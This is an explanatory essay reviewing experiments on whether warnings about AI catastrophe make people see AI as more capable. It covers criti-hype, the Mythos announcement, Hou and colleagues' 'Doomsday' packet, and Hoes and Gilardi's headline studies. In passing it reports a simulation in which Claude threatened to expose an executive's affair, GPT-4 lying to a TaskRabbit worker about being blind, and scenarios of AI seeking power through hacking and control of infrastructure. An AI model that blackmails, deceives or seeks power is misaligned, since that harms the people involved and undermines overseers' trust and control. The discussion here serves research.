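# Do warnings about AI catastrophe make people think AI is more capable? The experimental evidence

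## What does the criti-hype claim predict, and how would an experiment test it?

Criti-hype is criticism of a technology, or warning about it, that repeats inflated claims about the technology and so helps to advertise it. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word in a 2021 essay. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI in the United States, reports that he defined it as criticism that depends on hype about its target and adds to it. The paper's example is Senator Jeff Merkley's objection to emotion recognition, software that its makers say can read feelings from a face. Merkley feared that governments would use it to spot dissidents in public with great accuracy. His objection accepted the sellers' main claim and left out hiring and ordinary criminal investigations, where a wrong reading can also do harm.

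Critics have since applied the word to warnings about AI, as in Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which features Vinsel. They criticize catastrophic-risk messages, texts saying that AI could cause disaster for a whole society or for humanity. They hold that reading such a message leaves people impressed by AI.

### A warning that critics called marketing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes the company's reason, a "large increase in capabilities". Anthropic said Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers, and gave access only to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon. An opinion column in The Straits Times, *AI’s doomsday hype highlights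 the dark art of marketing*, listed the announcement among warnings going back to 2019, when OpenAI withheld its model GPT-2 as too dangerous before later releasing it without incident. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, also accused the company of marketing through fear, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. The Straits Times column had already cited Altman's own 2023 remark about existential risk as an example of the same tactic.

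Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Critics took the short interval since the April warning as proof of the criti-hype claim, but it is weak evidence because the company had added safeguards in the meantime and the warning was about cyberattacks, not human extinction.

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post saying that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, responded in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere, even correct, and still sell the product, whether or not the speaker intends it to. An experiment can test this claim by measuring how a warning affects the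 people who read it, though it can't establish what Anthropic or Coxon wanted.

### From warning to sale, step by step

Serazio argues that people who read a warning about AI catastrophe infer that AI is very capable, since a technology that could end civilisation must be powerful. This belief then makes them more willing to trust AI, use it, invest in it or defer to its builders. Serazio describes the leap from wiping out civilisation to handling work emails almost as a joke, but he thinks the industry's finances depend on it, because its investments pay off only if people adopt AI throughout their lives.

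An experiment first needs to check that participants read the articles. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave participants a short test after each article and discarded the answers of anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions right. Without a check like this, a study may find no effect only because participants weren't paying attention.

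If the critics are right that people infer capability from danger, people who read a catastrophic-risk message will rate AI as more capable than comparable people who read something else about AI. Finding no difference in a study large enough to detect a modest one would count against the critics' claim. So would finding that warned readers rated AI as less capable, which could plausibly happen if a story about a system escaping its makers' control led them to think the makers build bad systems. Most of these warnings concern future machines, so readers may also raise their estimate of AI in 2035 without changing their estimate of today's chatbots. That might help companies sell shares, but it is less clear that it would help them sell subscriptions now.

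If the criti-hype claim is right, trust should rise along with perceived capability. The Straits Times columnist suggests that warnings instead raise trust by making the speaker seem candid, regardless of how powerful AI seems. The columnist cites studies since the 1940s in which speakers who admitted the weaknesses of their case were more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people. A study that found more trust without any rise in perceived capability would therefore fit the columnist's theory and count against criti-hype.

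On adoption, the critics' claim predicts that warned readers will be more willing to use AI or pay for it, so a flat or falling result would count against it. Investment is the consequence commentators mention most, but the press offers only coincidences as evidence. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, notes in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos warning. Later in 2026, the company's shares fell below their flotation price for the first time on the day the news site Axios published staff warnings about unreleased models, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Prices move for many reasons, and nobody can observe what the valuation or share price would have been without the warnings.

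The claim's prediction about deference is less clear. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the public believes industry insiders, boosters and doomers alike, because it assumes that those who make the technology know it best. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that talk of danger helps to keep regulators away. If so, warnings should make readers more willing to leave decisions to the companies. But readers may instead demand that governments step in. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* itself acknowledges that inflated criticism can stir public opinion and perhaps lawmakers.

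A single warning can both increase and decrease people's willingness to use AI. Suppose that it raises perceived capability by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and that each extra point of perceived capability adds 0.3 points to willingness to use AI. The warning then raises willingness by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 points through perceived capability. If the fear it causes directly lowers willingness by 0.5 points, the total effect is 0.12 − 0.5 = −0.38. The critics would be right that the warning makes AI seem more capable, but wrong that it makes people more willing to use it. Researchers call an effect that works through an intermediate variable mediation, and it is difficult to estimate. They can randomly assign who reads the warning, but not what people believe about AI's capability, so the 0.3 may partly reflect an existing enthusiasm that makes some people both rate AI highly and want to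 use it.

### Four things to measure

Perceived capability is what people believe AI can do now or will be able to do, regardless of whether they think it is good or safe. Humanlikeness is how much people attribute thought, intention or feeling to AI (anthropomorphism). Trust is readiness to rely on AI, and willingness to adopt is readiness to use it, buy it or prefer it to a person.

Writers on hype often treat seeming human and being capable as the same thing. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) follows the philosopher Placani in treating humanlike description as part of hype, because words such as "think" and "understand" invite audiences to credit computers with more than they do. That is often so, but a machine can have one quality without the other, as a pocket calculator and a talking doll show. The Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves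 Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) also separates humanlikeness from usefulness. It argues that people are frightened by a machine that wants something, and that a machine with real wants would make a poor product because it would sometimes refuse to work in order to preserve itself. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in the essay, worries that people overestimate AI's abilities and trust it with tasks it should not have. An experiment would have to test whether the overestimate produces the trust.

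Hou and colleagues asked about two of the four separately. They asked participants whether AI would be as good as or better than human doctors at managing treatment in 10 to 20 years, and then whether they would prefer an AI system to a human doctor. They did the same for teachers.

A hypothetical respondent shows why the separation matters. Marta, a dental receptionist, answers some questions on a 1-to-7 scale, reads an article warning that AI systems may escape human control within a decade and shut down power grids, and then answers them again.

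| What Marta rates | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How capable AI is today | 4 | 4 |
| How capable AI will be in ten years | 4 | 6 |
| How far AI has intentions of its own | 2 | 4 |
| How far she trusts AI | 4 | 2 |
| How willing she is to use AI at work | 4 | 3 |

Marta now thinks AI will be very capable and wants to use it less at work. If a researcher averaged her five answers into one "attitude to AI" score, it would rise from 3.6 to 3.8, and the researcher would report that the article had almost no effect. Hou and colleagues report a similar average alongside their separate items. It combines six questions about AI replacing human work, some about competence and some about preference.

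### How an experiment isolates the effect of a text

Marta's change might still have little to do with what the article said. She may have read the news at lunch, or thought harder the second time. Researchers deal with this by random assignment, letting chance decide who reads what. If 40 of 200 volunteers use a chatbot every day, a random split will put about 20 of them in each half. It will also roughly balance age, temperament and other traits, including those nobody measured.

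The half that does not read the warning is the control group. If warned readers rate AI's future ability at 4.9 on average and the control group rates it at 4.5, the estimated effect is 0.4 points. This estimate depends on what the control group reads. If they read an article about gardening, the estimate includes whatever effect any article about AI would have had. If they read an article praising AI, the warning may seem to lower ratings when the praise raised the control group's ratings.

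Many of the relevant studies are framing experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read texts that present an issue differently. In emphasis framing, the texts stress different considerations. For example, 100 people might read about AI missing tumours while another 100 read about AI catching them early. A stricter kind of framing keeps the facts identical, such as telling one group that 90% of patients survive and the other that 10% die. Emphasis frames carry different information, so readers may change their minds because of the slant or because they learned something new.

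Pre-post change is the difference between a person's answers before and after reading. If the warned group climbs from 4.0 to 4.6 and the control group from 4.0 to 4.5, the warning accounts for 0.1 of the 0.6-point rise. Hou and colleagues tested a "Doomsday" packet of three articles on catastrophic risks and major harms of AI by asking whether the average change among its 97 readers differed from zero. That test can detect whether answers changed during the session, but it can't show how much they would have changed after reading other articles about AI. On some topics, the questions also differed before and after reading.

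Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. This prevents them from testing many outcomes and then picking out one that was positive by chance. The usual threshold for a positive finding produces a false positive 5% of the time when there is no real effect, so a study of 20 independent outcomes with no real effects has about a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

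Two numbers describe the size of an effect. The standardised effect, d, is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread. If the difference is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 1.6, d is 0.25, and the average warned reader gives a higher rating than about 60% of the control group. The regression coefficient, b, is the change in the outcome, in the units of the question, that goes with a one-unit increase in some factor when the other factors in the calculation are held constant. If a researcher codes the warning as 1 and the control text as 0, a b of 0.4 means that the warning raises the average rating by 0.4 points. That is noticeable on a seven-point scale but trivial on a hundred-point one, so d is more useful for comparing results across scales.

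A study needs roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.25. A study with 50 per group will usually miss an effect that size, so its failure to find a significant effect is poor evidence that warnings leave perceived capability unchanged. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the text had no effect. A low p-value is therefore a reason to reject "no effect", but a high one is not a reason to accept it.

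The Bayes factor is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the critics are wrong. It is how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. BF10 = 6 means the data are six times more likely if the text has an effect, and BF01 = 6 means they are six times more likely if it has none. Values near 1 favor neither hypothesis, and many analysts treat anything below 3 as inconclusive. As Hou and colleagues explain, this separates evidence of no meaningful effect from too little data to tell. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect, so a very large sample can produce a huge Bayes factor for a tiny shift. It also depends on how large an effect the researchers expected beforehand, which is why Hou and colleagues repeated some comparisons with the expected range of effects set at half and at one and a half times its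 original width.

### More capable than what?

Even if a well-run experiment clearly showed that warnings raise perceived capability, it would not show that they create hype. LaCroix and colleagues adopt Placani's definition of hype as misrepresenting and overinflating what AI can do, and Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, likewise traces the dangers of hype, including harmful products and misguided policy, to overestimated capability. A rise in perceived capability could instead make people's beliefs more accurate if they had underestimated AI.

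So a study needs a correct answer to compare people's guesses with. Suppose researchers plant 100 flaws in a program, run the best available model on it, and ask people to guess how many flaws the model found. The control group guesses 40 and the warned group guesses 60. If the model found 70, the warning reduced the error from 30 to 10. If it found 45, the warning turned a guess that was 5 too low into one that was 15 too high, as the criti-hype claim predicts.

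Some famous stories about AI would yield questions with known answers. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences how GPT-4, an OpenAI model, hired a human on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle for it and lied about being blind. According to the transcripts that Quanta Magazine consulted, researchers had told the model to hire someone, supplied the account and a false name, and prompted it when it lost track. The model came up with the excuse about poor eyesight itself. A questionnaire could ask warned readers who thought of hiring a human, and the transcripts would show that "the model" is the wrong answer.

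For Mythos, the standard itself is disputed. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that cybersecurity experts agreed its abilities matter, but some doubted the most alarming claims. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, judged the model only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. Researchers can sometimes settle such disputes by testing the model on an agreed task. Beliefs about what AI will do in ten years cannot yet be tested this way. The best available substitute is expert forecasts, which may prove too high or too low.

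## Do catastrophe warnings make people rate AI as more capable?

The closest direct test is a June 2026 study by Hou and colleagues. It mainly tested whether humanlike descriptions of AI change people's opinions, and 718 of its 815 participants read ordinary articles about AI, with or without such language. The other 97 read the "Doomsday" packet, which warned of catastrophic risk and was included to show that a few pages of reading can change opinions at all. Although the study was not designed around the criti-hype claim, these 97 people gave several ratings of what AI will be able to do, both before and after reading the packet.

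### What the participants read

Hou and colleagues recruited Americans between January and May 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They removed anyone who had a computing degree or had taken a course on AI. Of the remaining participants, about 89% had tried a chatbot, and 41% said they interacted with AI systems frequently or very frequently. People with that much experience have seen for themselves what a chatbot can do, so an article may change their estimate of AI's capabilities less.

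All participants answered a survey, read three articles, taking a short test after each, and then answered a second survey. The Doomsday packet was seven or eight pages long. Its first article, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 paper from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes how AI systems might seek power by hacking, gathering resources, influencing politics and controlling infrastructure. The second was a 2023 New York Times article on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI who had left Google and was warning about the technology. The third was Anthropic's 2025 report on "agentic misalignment", which describes a simulation in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

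These articles contain mixed evidence about AI's capability. A model that blackmails an executive seems cunning. But the packet also describes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive tweets within a day of its release in 2016, and Tay looks more like a botched product than an increasingly powerful AI. Hinton's immediate concern in the article was an ordinary harm, a flood of false information online.

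Two of the four comparison groups read about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their packet included OpenAI's announcement of a model called o1-preview, which compares the model's answers on difficult tests to those of PhD students. The other two groups read about recommendation systems, the software that Netflix and Amazon use to suggest films and products. All four are called neutral groups here because none of their packets was a warning, although the language-model packet did include an article about how poorly researchers understand such systems.

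### Doctors, teachers and experts

Three of the survey questions come close to measuring perceived capability. Two are about whether AI will be as good as or better than human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years. In the third, participants could choose the view that AI may help human experts, who will still be needed, the view that "AI systems will replace human experts, putting them out of a job", or "unsure". None of the questions was about how capable AI is today.

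The table shows the change in the share of people who chose the answer more favourable to AI's abilities. The last row averages these three questions with three others about AI replacing human work and companionship.

| What participants expected | Change among Doomsday readers (percentage points) | Change in the neutral groups | Bayes factor for the Doomsday change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will match or beat doctors | −4 | −6 to 0 | BF01 = 2.25 |
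| AI will match or beat teachers | +4 | −1 to +4 | BF01 = 1.80 |
| AI will replace human experts | +9 | −3 to +4 | BF10 = 2.60 |
| Average of all six questions | 0 | −1 to +2 | BF01 = 7.01 |

Answers to the doctor and teacher questions do not show that warnings about the end of civilisation make people think AI is good at everyday work. Among Doomsday readers who gave a definite answer, the share who expected AI to match doctors fell from 35% before reading to 31% afterwards, while the share who expected it to match teachers rose by about four points. Both changes have a margin of error of roughly seven points, so the study cannot rule out a modest rise or no change.

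The doctor result includes only 82 of the 97 Doomsday readers, apparently because the rest answered "unsure" at least once. It would therefore leave out anyone the packet moved from "unsure" to "as good as doctors".

The questions may also not be sensitive enough to detect a real change of opinion. The language-model groups read a company's claim that its model performs like a PhD student, yet the share who expected AI to match doctors stayed the same in one group and fell by five points in the other. If such direct praise does not raise that share, a warning's failure to raise it is weak evidence against the critics.

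### The nine-point rise

The critics' best support comes from the question about experts. The share of Doomsday readers who expected AI to put experts out of a job rose by about nine percentage points after reading (p = .032). This increase was statistically significant on its own, but not after Hou and colleagues corrected for having tested 13 outcomes.

The Bayes factor of 2.60 is also weaker evidence than the p-value might suggest. For yes-or-no questions, Hou and colleagues assumed that effects would typically be around 12.5 percentage points in either direction. The hypothesis that the packet has an effect therefore spreads probability over a wide range of results, from large falls to large rises, while the hypothesis of no effect concentrates it near zero.

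If the no-effect curve has a height of 1 at zero, it falls to about 0.09 at a rise of nine points. The effect curve starts lower but is flatter, and its height there is about 0.25. The ratio of the two heights is roughly 2.7, close to the published 2.60, so the observed rise is between two and three times as likely if the packet has an effect. If Hou and colleagues had expected effects half as large, the ratio would have been about 2.9, still below the usual cut-off of 3.

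These calculations compare the Doomsday readers only with themselves. The neutral groups also rose by about one point on average, so the Doomsday readers' rise was about eight points larger. A rough calculation from the published p-values gives a p-value of about .08 for that difference. This is weak evidence of an effect, and a larger study could easily confirm it or find no effect.

Even a confirmed rise would be hard to interpret, because the statement about experts combines a claim about AI's ability with an unpleasant outcome, people losing their jobs. Someone who finished the packet feeling gloomier about AI in general might choose that statement because it is the bleaker of the two, without having changed their mind about what AI can do. The doctor and teacher questions don't have this problem, and they showed no clear rise.

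The average of all six questions stayed at 0.20, meaning that about one answer in five favoured AI. Its Bayes factor is the strongest evidence of no change in the table, and it would remain above 3 if the expected effect were half as large. But the rise on experts was cancelled out by falls of about six points on wanting an AI doctor, four on wanting an AI teacher, and three on whether AI can substitute for human company. The flat average is therefore good evidence that readers did not become more favourable to AI in general, but it can't show whether they came to think AI more capable while wanting it less.

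### Where the packet clearly changed opinions

The Doomsday readers did respond to what they read. Their average rating of AI's impact on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 for the change. The drop was moderate, about a tenth of the scale's range. The neutral groups became slightly more positive over the same period, by 0.05 to 0.13 points, so the Doomsday readers fell by 0.45 to 0.53 points relative to them.

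The Doomsday readers' confidence in safety testing also fell, from 2.17 to 1.85 (Bayes factor 36.87), but the questions before and after reading differed. The first survey asked how far testing can eliminate flaws, prevent hacking and prevent harm to people, while the second asked how far it can prevent misuse, false statements and unexpected outcomes. The neutral groups' ratings rose by 0.13 to 0.27, so the Doomsday readers' ratings fell by 0.45 to 0.59 points relative to the neutral groups. Only the societal-impact and safety-testing results among the Doomsday readers survived the correction for testing many outcomes.

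Readers may doubt AI testing because they think AI has become too powerful to test, or because they think it is not very capable. Someone who remembers Claude's blackmail may conclude that a clever system can fool its testers, while someone who remembers Tay may conclude that companies release bad products. Hou and colleagues' questions can't distinguish between these reasons.

They also asked who is to blame when AI causes harm, such as when a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergies. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3). Readers of the packet might have blamed the AI system more if the packet had made it seem like a powerful actor in its own right. The AI system's average rank moved only from 2.24 to 2.17, an inconclusive change, and the Bayes factors for users and developers favoured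 no change.

### The fall that may hide a rise

Hou and colleagues classed the most interesting result for the criti-hype claim as inconclusive. They measured fear of losing control to AI by asking people how much they agreed with three statements before reading and three different ones afterwards.

The first set contained mild claims that AI systems can influence people's opinions, that humans may come to rely on them too much, and that more advanced systems may become harder to override. The second set contained more extreme claims that AI may increasingly act in ways that nobody fully understands, that future AI may become harmful and impossible to control, and that "humans may no longer be able to turn them off". Most people will agree less with the second set even if their opinions haven't changed.

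A school example shows how this affects a before-and-after comparison. Two classes both average 80 on an easy test on Monday. One class gets extra tutoring, and on Friday both take a much harder test. The tutored class averages 77 and the other averages 65. The tutoring was worth about 12 points, because the tutored class fell by 3 points while the other fell by 15. Someone who looked only at the tutored class would see its average fall and conclude that the tutoring did nothing.

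Hou and colleagues' analysis of the Doomsday packet looked only at the tutored class. Agreement among Doomsday readers fell from 3.21 to 3.07, a change of −0.14, and the researchers asked whether that change differed from zero. It did not clearly do so (BF01 = 1.47, p = .092). Agreement in the neutral groups fell much further:

| What the group read | Before | After | Change | Doomsday change minus this change |
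|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday packet | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | |
| Language models, humanlike wording | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 | 0.15 |
| Language models, plain wording | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 | 0.27 |
| Recommendation systems, humanlike wording | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 | 0.61 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 | 0.55 |

Compared with the neutral groups, the Doomsday readers became 0.15 to 0.61 points more willing to agree that humans may lose control. All five groups started at nearly the same level and answered the same questions, so the harder wording of the second set cannot by itself explain the gap. Hou and colleagues subtracted one group's change from another's in this way to study the effect of humanlike wording, but they did not report this comparison for the Doomsday packet.

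The comparison is only suggestive, partly because the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of neutral group. If answers varied as widely in the neutral groups as among the Doomsday readers, each gap has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so the smallest gap, 0.15, could be due to chance. The two gaps above 0.5 are too large to plausibly be due to chance, but both come from comparisons with people who read about recommendation systems. Reading how Netflix picks films may make it seem absurd that humans could be unable to turn AI off, so part of those gaps may come from the neutral text reassuring people rather than the warning alarming them.

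The language-model packets may bias the comparison the other way. They included the article saying that nobody knows exactly how these models work, and one statement in the second survey was that AI may act in ways that nobody fully understands. Readers of that article had good reason to agree with the statement without having read any warning of catastrophe, which would make the gap between them and the Doomsday readers too small. A packet about an unrelated subject would have avoided both problems.

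The groups may also differ in ways that the reading did not cause. Hou and colleagues discarded people who failed a reading test, and each packet had its own articles and test. If the Doomsday test was easier or harder than the others, it may have left a different kind of person in that group. Similar starting scores make this less worrying, but they don't rule it out. The comparison also comes from looking through published averages afterwards, not from a preregistered plan.

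Hou and colleagues have published the anonymised answers and their analysis code, so another researcher could easily reduce some of these doubts by testing the gap properly and checking which of the three statements produced it. The second check matters because someone can agree that nobody understands AI without believing it is capable, whereas agreeing that humans may be unable to switch it off comes closer to crediting it with power. The researchers also suggest that future studies shuffle the questions across the two surveys so that neither gets all the extreme ones.

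If the gap is real, it fits a narrower version of the critics' claim. Readers of the packet would have come to see AI as harder to control, but not as a better doctor or teacher. That roughly matches the articles, which were about hacking, blackmail and the pursuit of power rather than treating patients. A company selling medical software would gain little from such a belief, but one asking investors to fund very powerful future systems might gain more. The study included no questions about buying or investing, so it cannot test either possibility.

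### Other measures that come close

Searches of preprint and medical databases found no other experiment that gave people a message about catastrophic AI risk and then asked how capable or intelligent AI is. The searches were short, so one may exist. The closest study they found is about ordinary harms.

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, ran two experiments on adults in Germany in August 2025. In the first, 862 people read a news article about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than physicians did. One version stressed progress and benefits, while the risk version stressed uncertainty, harm and accountability. Both versions reported an impressive ability.

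Readers then rated the chatbot's usefulness, meaning how much it would help people learn and perform better, and its credibility, meaning how accurate its information seemed. Usefulness differs from capability, because a very capable system can be useless to someone who doesn't trust it or doesn't need it. But if talk of risk makes AI look more impressive, the risk version should have raised these ratings.

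In the headline result, readers of the progress version instead rated the chatbot 0.35 points more useful on a seven-point scale (p = .015), although the difference was not significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. The progress version's lead in credibility was 0.27 points (p = .058). These figures apply only to readers whose article described the chatbot without any special wording. Other articles called it either warm and empathetic or precise and objective.

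In the researchers' model, the two versions are almost level on usefulness for the warm chatbot, while the risk version leads by 0.26 points for the precise one. Averaged over all three descriptions, the progress version leads by only about 0.03 points. Credibility shows a similar pattern, with an average lead of about 0.12. So talk of ordinary risks did not reliably make the chatbot seem better or worse. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that the descriptions mattered most in the risk version because they reassured worried readers. If so, the precise chatbot's description, rather than the risks, would explain its higher usefulness rating.

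In the second experiment, another 868 people read either a progress or a risk article about AI and labour shortages, then used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain to a machine. Those who had read the progress article rated the chatbot only 0.15 points higher on both usefulness and credibility, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Silva Luna and colleagues did find an indirect effect. The risk article made people more afraid, and more fearful people rated the chatbot lower, by about 0.06 points for usefulness and 0.04 for credibility. This is the opposite of what the criti-hype claim predicts, but the effect is tiny. Fear itself also may not have lowered the ratings, because this is a mediation estimate and the researchers did not assign people to be afraid.

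Neither experiment included a group that read a neutral article or no article, so they can't separate the effect of the risks from the effect of the praise. The quality of the answers is also a concern. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but relaxed the rule before analysing the data, after finding that it would remove about three-quarters of the participants. People who click through a survey this way add noise, which makes a real effect harder to find.

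Other experiments have either shown people catastrophe warnings or asked them how capable they think AI is, but not both. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested whether catastrophe warnings draw attention away from present harms. Participants read headlines about existential threats, immediate dangers, or AI's beneficial capabilities, and a control group read no headlines. The same four groups could also be used to test whether catastrophe warnings raise perceived capability, and whether they do so as much as open praise.

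In *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media*, 170 Americans read about either platforms where AI agents talk to one another with little human involvement or AI applications that serve people. Those who read about the AI-only platforms then saw AI as more of an existential threat. The article they read was not a catastrophe warning, and the reported outcomes are threat and anxiety, so the result doesn't show whether they also thought the agents were more capable.

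*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on AI existential risk in March 2026. It covers how their estimates of the risk, their confidence in those estimates and the priority they gave to reducing the risk changed after the talk. These questions do not measure how capable the audience thought AI was.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) studied how different descriptions of chatbots change the mental capacities that people attribute to them. That outcome is closer to the question here, but the descriptions are less relevant because they were not about risk.

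## Do they make people expect catastrophe, and is that the same as crediting AI with power?

Critics of doom talk often treat fear of AI and awe of it as one belief, but researchers have measured the fear far more often than the awe. Those measurements are indirect evidence for the criti-hype claim only if fear and awe go together. Otherwise, even a large rise in people's estimates of extinction risk would be little evidence that they think AI is more capable.

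### Five headlines about extinction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest experiments on catastrophe warnings and published them in PNAS in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. This complaint is closely related to criti-hype, because those who make it add that the distraction suits technology companies.

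Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants recruited through Prolific. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits, while a control group read none. They started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style or political slant would not affect the answers.

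They registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so they also report p-values adjusted for the number of tests. The table shows by how many points on the answer scale the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings, with the adjusted p-value in brackets.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential disaster | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
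| AI's capability to cause existential disaster | 1–10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made existential disaster seem more plausible, but the effect was small. Ratings rose by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, about 6% of its range, though five headlines are much less reading than the three articles in the Doomsday packet. On the ten-point scale, the rise was about 3% of the range and was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment. The control group read nothing, so part of the rise may come from seeing any five headlines about AI.

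The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. Only the lower impact rating in Study 2 pointed that way, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment and did not recur in Study 3. In Study 3, people also rated AI as less capable of causing existential disaster than of causing immediate harms or bringing benefits. The warnings raised that lowest rating only slightly.

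Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. A writer on the forum LessWrong objects, in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, that the ratings show only that people find catastrophe less likely. Someone may think a house fire is unlikely and still worry about it more than about a dripping tap. The impact ratings don't settle this, because people rated existential and immediate risks about equally. Taken literally, that would make a threat to human survival no more significant than misinformation, so many people probably did not take the scale literally.

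The same post quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and now says he was wrong. He distinguishes possible distraction in individuals' opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from possible distraction among groups that lobby for policy. A similar distinction applies to criti-hype, since a warning might impress investors or legislators without impressing the people who take surveys on Prolific.

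### What "capable" meant

The "capability" ratings in the table come from an ambiguous question, so they don't cleanly test criti-hype. Participants rated "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone who believes that AI could design a plague, but that governments will prevent it, has no clear way to answer. A higher rating might mean that participants thought AI was more powerful, or that they thought people were less likely to keep it under control.

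Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after Study 1. In Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be, and in Study 3 they asked separate questions about capability, likelihood and impact. That made it easier to see whether people answered them differently, but the capability question still mixed "will cause" with "be capable of causing".

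A better sign that warnings make AI look powerful would be that readers rate it as more capable of causing disasters, causing everyday harms and bringing benefits. If warnings only make AI look bad, the ratings for harms should rise while those for benefits stay flat or fall.

The harm ratings do move together to some extent. Ratings of immediate harms rose about two-thirds as much as ratings of existential disaster in Study 1 and about half as much in Study 3, though the Study 3 rise in immediate harms was no longer significant after adjustment. But a weak system can cause immediate harms as easily as a powerful one. A hiring program that learned to reject women from biased records is harmful because it is bad at its job. The benefit ratings would show whether people came to see AI as more powerful or just as worse. Hoes and Gilardi collected these ratings and plotted each group's average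 for Study 3, but their article gives no estimate of how the existential-risk headlines changed them.

Study 2 also measured what Hoes and Gilardi call "perceived power of AI", which sounds closer to perceived capability than anything else they measured. Their article lists this outcome but reports no result for it. If the researchers split the 3,000 participants evenly, each group had about 750 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.15. Even a null result would therefore count against the critics, provided that the question separates power from danger. The researchers have deposited their data and code in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so others can run the comparison.

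### How far estimates of extinction move

Smaller studies asked people to estimate the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. The largest increases in these estimates come from studies without a control group.

*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes ten surveys that Alexia Georgiadis conducted for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise awareness of such risks. Each survey had 50 American or Dutch participants, whom she also recruited through Prolific. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

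Georgiadis also asked people to rank events that might cause human extinction. She counted a message as effective for anyone who then ranked AI higher or named it for the first time. On average, 40% of participants met this standard, with results from the ten surveys ranging from 26% to 64%. But she grouped people who ranked AI lower with people who didn't change. Suppose an article has no effect, but careless answers lead 15 out of 100 readers to rank AI higher and another 15 to rank it lower. By this standard, the article would have raised awareness in 15% of its readers. The change in the average estimate doesn't have this flaw, because random rises and falls roughly cancel out.

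*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes the Harvard event, which also had no control group. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, gave a 13-minute talk. He then answered questions from the audience and from the physicist Greg Kestin, who also raised counterarguments. Soares and Kestin organised the event and wrote the report together. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered surveys both before and after.

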